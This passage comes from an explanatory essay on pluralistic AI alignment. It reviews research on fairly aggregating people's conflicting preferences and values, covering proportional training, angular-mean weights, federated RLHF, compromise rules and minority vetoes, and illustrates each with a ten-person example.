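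The participants were 1,649 American adults recruited online. They saw each dilemma twice, with the options in a different order, and the researchers counted only choices that stayed the same. The researchers also gave 27 models each dilemma in 21 wordings and both orders, then kept the 23 that answered consistently enough.

| Value | People who put it first (per cent) | Models that put it first |
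|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6 | 9 |
| Honesty | 22.6 | 7 |
| Autonomy | 19.2 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 18.1 | 0 |
| Equity | 7.6 | 7 |

About 37 per cent of participants gave top priority to a value that no model put first. Seven models shared the smallest group's top priority, but none shared those of two much larger groups, so this isn't majority rule. In three of the ten dilemmas, most models chose against the majority of participants. One was about satire, where 74 per cent of participants favoured autonomy, the largest majority in the study.

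Newer models differed more from the participants on this point. Across six model families, the share of choices favouring autonomy when little was at stake fell by an average of 22 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest. That share hardly changed when the stakes were high, so Mitic and colleagues doubt that safety training is simply working as intended.

They also emphasise that no model gives more than half its weight to any one value, but the test's design nearly guarantees this. Each value appears in only four of the ten dilemmas, so a model that answers all ten consistently can't give any value more than 40 per cent. The counts in the table don't have this problem, but they depend on an American sample, on dilemmas the researchers wrote, and on the models' default behaviour, which users can often change by asking. If developers' own choices produced these defaults, a fairer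 way of combining users' feedback wouldn't be enough to change them.

### Giving each group its share of the answers

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a method that brings time-sharing into training, aiming to make the probability of each answer match the share of people who like it best. NLHF, or Nash learning from human feedback, is a variant of RLHF that looks for a mix of answers no other mix can beat. With two answers, it also always picks the more popular one, even if the difference is slight.

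Anonymous comparisons don't reveal what share of people rank an answer first, because different populations can produce the same results. But they do set an upper limit. Everyone who ranks an answer first prefers it in every comparison with another answer, so their share can't exceed the answer's lowest support in any of those comparisons. The method finds this limit for each answer, then divides it by the sum of all the limits. For the ten people, that sum is 1.1.

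| Option | Share who like it best | Upper limit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The nine now average 0.89 and the tenth person averages 0.15. Each favourite gets at least 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent, of its proportional share. A developer can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons alone. The method also limits what people can gain by lying. If the tenth person claimed to like C least, the probability of B would rise to 0.1, but C would drop out and her average would fall to 0.1.

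The guarantee weakens as the number of options grows. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based only on comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/*M* of its share, where *M* is the number of options. With 20 films, the limit is a tenth of the group's share.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard training recommended films that people preferred to a random one 78 per cent of the time, but gave at least one group none of its share. The proportional method did so only 60 per cent of the time, but gave every group at least 49 per cent of its share. Developers can choose a setting in between. However, Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both guarantee every group a share and always pick an option that beats each of the others by majority vote. The method worked less well on language models. On questions about favourite colours,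 the worst-served group got only 9 per cent of its share, although standard training gave it almost nothing.

A bigger limitation is that the method aims to represent only people's favourites. C gets a probability of 0.09 because the comparisons don't rule out that someone likes it best. If the system knew everyone's full ranking, perfect proportionality would give C a probability of zero, even though it is the only option that everyone finds acceptable.

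### One set of weights for many decisions

Some organisations want a fixed rule that people can inspect, rather than answers that vary at random. The food charity in Pittsburgh, for example, could combine its participants' weights for factors such as poverty and travel time into one set and use it for every donation. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) show how such a rule can be proportional over time.

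Averaging the weights, the obvious method, fails when people disagree completely. Suppose nine people share one set of weights and the tenth has exactly the opposite set. The average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the nine's weights. This produces the same ranking as theirs, so the tenth person never gets her way.

Baharav and colleagues treat each set of weights as a direction, like an arrow, and choose the direction that minimises

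Σ α · (angle)²

where α is a group's share of the population and the angle is the one between its direction and the chosen one. They call the result the angular mean. In this example it lies 18 degrees from the nine's direction and 162 degrees from the tenth person's. If the items to be ranked are spread evenly in all directions, two rules agree on a share of pairs equal to 1 − angle/180. The nine therefore agree with the result on 90 per cent of pairs and the tenth person on 10 per cent.

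Under that condition, the angular mean always agrees with each group on a proportion of pairs at least as large as the group's share of the population, averaged over many decisions. No fixed set of weights can guarantee this for every batch of items, but the shortfall shrinks as batches get larger.

This guarantee is weak because two people with unrelated views would agree on about half of all pairs by chance, while the rule guarantees a tenth of the population agreement on only a tenth. People also count as one group only if their weights are identical, so forty people with almost the same weights may each be guaranteed only a fortieth of the agreement they would get as a group.

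Baharav and colleagues tested the rule on data from the food charity, the Moral Machine and a study of kidney allocation. People's weights were similar enough that averaging them worked about as well as the angular mean. The rules differed more when the researchers kept only the two features that produced the most disagreement. In that test, among the 404 people in the kidney data, the person worst served by each rule agreed with the average on less than 0.1 per cent of pairs and with the angular mean on about 0.8 per cent. The angular mean's result satisfies the guarantee, which requires only 0.25 per cent for one person in 404, but few people would feel represented by it. A more flexible rule, which reduces people's influence within a ranking once they get something they like, raised the lowest agreement to about 19 per cent, but it can't be written as one set of weights.

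### Helping groups that have done badly

A system that knows which group each person belongs to can give more weight to groups it has served badly. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested this with survey data from many countries, treating each country as a group. ("Federated" means that each group keeps its data and sends only scores to a central server.)

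In each round of training, the language model answers survey questions and each group scores the answers. If the scores are similar across groups, the server takes a plain average. Otherwise it gives each group a weight based on its past score *h*:

weight ∝ exp((1 − *h*) / 0.1)

It then combines the scores in a way that lets groups with large weights dominate. The weights are very sensitive to past scores, and lower scores get larger weights. If two groups have past scores of 0.9 and 0.5, their weights are about 0.02 and 0.98.

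Srewa and colleagues report that this adaptive method is consistently fairer, but their results are mixed. With one of the reward measures they recommend, the method and plain averaging had the same fairness, average and worst-group scores on that measure, to two decimal places. When the model had to rank answers and training rewarded it for getting the positions right, the adaptive method had a higher average score on that measure (0.61 against 0.58), but the worst-served country scored slightly higher under plain averaging (0.47 against 0.45). The method also offers no guarantee for any group.

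It also ignores the size of groups. If the nine form one group and the tenth person another, even a plain average of the two groups' scores selects C, which scores 0.75 against 0.5 for A, but if all ten are separate groups, it selects A. As with the parties in the moral parliament, whoever draws the boundaries between groups may decide the result before the adaptive weights have any effect.

### From the total to the worst-off

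Another approach is to look for a compromise and decide how much attention to pay to the people furthest from it. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, describe a family of rules, developed by Lera-Leri and colleagues, that does this with a single number *p*. For one weight, the rule picks the *x* that minimises

Σ |*x* − *x*ᵢ|^*p*

where *x*ᵢ is the weight that person *i* wants. Suppose nine people want safety to have a weight of 0.2 and the tenth wants 0.8.

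| *p* | Compromise weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.35 |
| unlimited | 0.5 |

At the utilitarian end, where *p* = 1, the tenth person has no effect on the result. When *p* = 2, the result is the average, so she moves it a tenth of the way towards her view. At the egalitarian end, the rule minimises the largest distance between the result and anyone's view, so the result is halfway between the two views. It would be the same if nine thousand people disagreed with her instead of nine.

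The egalitarian end gives a minority the most protection but also the most reason to exaggerate. There, the tenth person could raise the compromise from 0.5 to 0.6 by claiming to want a weight of 1, whereas with *p* = 2 the same claim would raise it only from 0.26 to 0.28. The mathematics does not determine which *p* is right. If people had meta-preferences about how far to favour the worst-off, it would be natural to use them to choose *p*.

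A compromise on weights may not change any decisions, though. If the town would choose a different option only when safety had a weight above 0.4, then *p* = 3 would bring the weight closer to what the tenth person wants without changing the town's choice.

### Separate agreements for separate groups

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues propose a method that lets people who disagree form several agreements instead of one common compromise. Each person states how much each value matters, how well each option serves it, and how far they are willing to move from these views. The method links people whose views are close enough for both of them. Each person's position then moves towards those of the people they are linked to, while their original view pulls it back. Links break when two positions get too far apart, and new ones can form. Eventually everyone in a linked group reaches the same position,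 which maximises the total utility of that group.

The researchers applied this method to 876 people who took part in a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. With the narrowest limits on how far people would move, the method produced 45 groups, many with only one person. Wider limits produced eight groups, then three, then one. With eight groups, one group's favourite policy was another's least favourite. In a second test, on attitudes to religion, divorce and same-sex parents in 36 European countries, the method produced 11 groups, then two, then one.

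People were generally closer to their own group's agreement than to a single agreement for everyone, as one would expect when groups can be as small as one person. Limiting how far anyone has to move is attractive, but the researchers set the limits from the distances between people's views instead of asking anyone. The eight groups would still have to agree on one energy policy for the municipality, just as the town has to agree on how to use its one field.

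In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) apply a similar approach to AI agents that act over many steps. Their method learns one shared account of what each value means, several sets of weights, and a way of behaving for each set. They measure success partly by how well the weights assigned to each person predict that person's preferences, averaged over everyone, which can hide poor predictions for a minority. If the weights predicted nine people's preferences correctly in every comparison but a tenth person's in only half, the average would still be 95 per cent.

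The number of separate models also matters. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how well *k* rankings can represent a whole population. It proves that the *k* rankings can always be chosen so that groups that agree on their top options get a proportional number of them, rounded down. A group smaller than 1/*k* of the population is therefore guaranteed none. The system would need ten rankings, one for every person, to guarantee the tenth person a ranking that puts B first.

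With fewer models than groups, someone has to decide whom to leave out. Mitic and colleagues calculated how well imaginary models, each devoted to one value, would suit their participants. Each person's shortfall was the gap between the best model available to them and their ideal. The best three models for the average participant were devoted to safety, honesty and autonomy. These reduced the average shortfall from 0.140 to 0.032, but raised it from 0.175 to 0.215 for people who put equity first, the smallest group. If the three were chosen to help the worst-served group instead, no group's shortfall would exceed 0.093, and the average would be 0.045, which seems a small increase for that protection. However, the calculation assumes that a model devoted only to safety would best serve someone who cares most about safety. Ruth would not want such a model, because she wants neither of her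 two values sacrificed entirely.

### Dissent that blocks

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would protect minority values in a different way. The AI would need strong and widespread agreement before acting, but a smaller amount of strong disagreement would be enough to stop it.

A simple version would let the AI choose an option only if at least eight of the ten people value it at 0.7 or more and nobody values it below 0.3. Option A has nine supporters, but the tenth person blocks it. B fails because it has only one supporter, and C passes because everyone values it at 0.7 or more. If C weren't available, the AI would do nothing.

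This principle makes sense for a very powerful AI, whose mistakes might be impossible to undo. It protects people from the AI's actions but not from its inaction. If the tenth person had a rare disease and the others strongly objected to the treatment, their dissent would block it. The principle also counts only the dissent people would feel after reflection. If the AI predicted that the members of a small religious group would lose their faith once they knew more, they couldn't use the principle to protect that faith.

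### When the majority cares about the minority

So far the nine have cared only about their own results. Suppose each of them also loses 0.13 whenever someone ends up with nothing. A is then worth 0.87 to each of the nine, for a total of 7.83, while C still totals 7.9. The same summing rule now selects C.

The margin is narrow, since A would win by 7.92 to 7.9 if each of the nine lost only 0.12. In a larger majority, each person would have to lose more to keep A from winning. With 99 people instead of nine, each would have to lose more than about 0.193. A loss of 0.2 each is enough for a majority of any size, because each member gives up 0.2 by moving to C.

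The nine people's concern is a preference about outcomes, so it belongs in their utility functions and other values can outweigh it. If C were worth 0.75 to each of them instead of 0.8, its total would be 7.45 and A would win again. A demand that the system must never choose an option that leaves a person with nothing is different, because it is a meta-preference about the rule. It would exclude A in both cases.

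People with either view could say that nobody should end up with nothing. A system could find out which view they mean by asking what they would want if protecting the tenth person meant larger losses for everyone else. It should avoid counting the same remark both as a loss of utility and as a demand about the rule. It also has to find out what they mean by "nothing", because on these scales everyone's worst option has a utility of 0, even if they would hardly mind getting it.

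Moore and colleagues' experiment on compromises suggests that many people have some concern of this kind, though its participants had no personal stake. A system that left out all preferences about other people would ignore this concern and go back to A.

If the nine don't care, the tenth person needs protection that doesn't depend on their goodwill. Her own wish to count for more can't provide it, and neither can a vote on the rule. The nine could also reflect, understand her situation perfectly and still prefer A. So she needs a proportional share, a minimum or a veto that a simple majority can't remove.

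That means imposing a rule on nine people who would rather not have it, and the total loss can be large. If there were nine thousand people instead of nine, moving from A to C would lower their total utility by 1,800 and raise one person's by 0.7. Many people would accept that loss if the move let her practise her religion, but few would if it let her see a film she liked. A guaranteed minimum or a veto therefore needs a description of the harms it covers. That description can't come from the utilities, because her worst option scores 0 in both cases.
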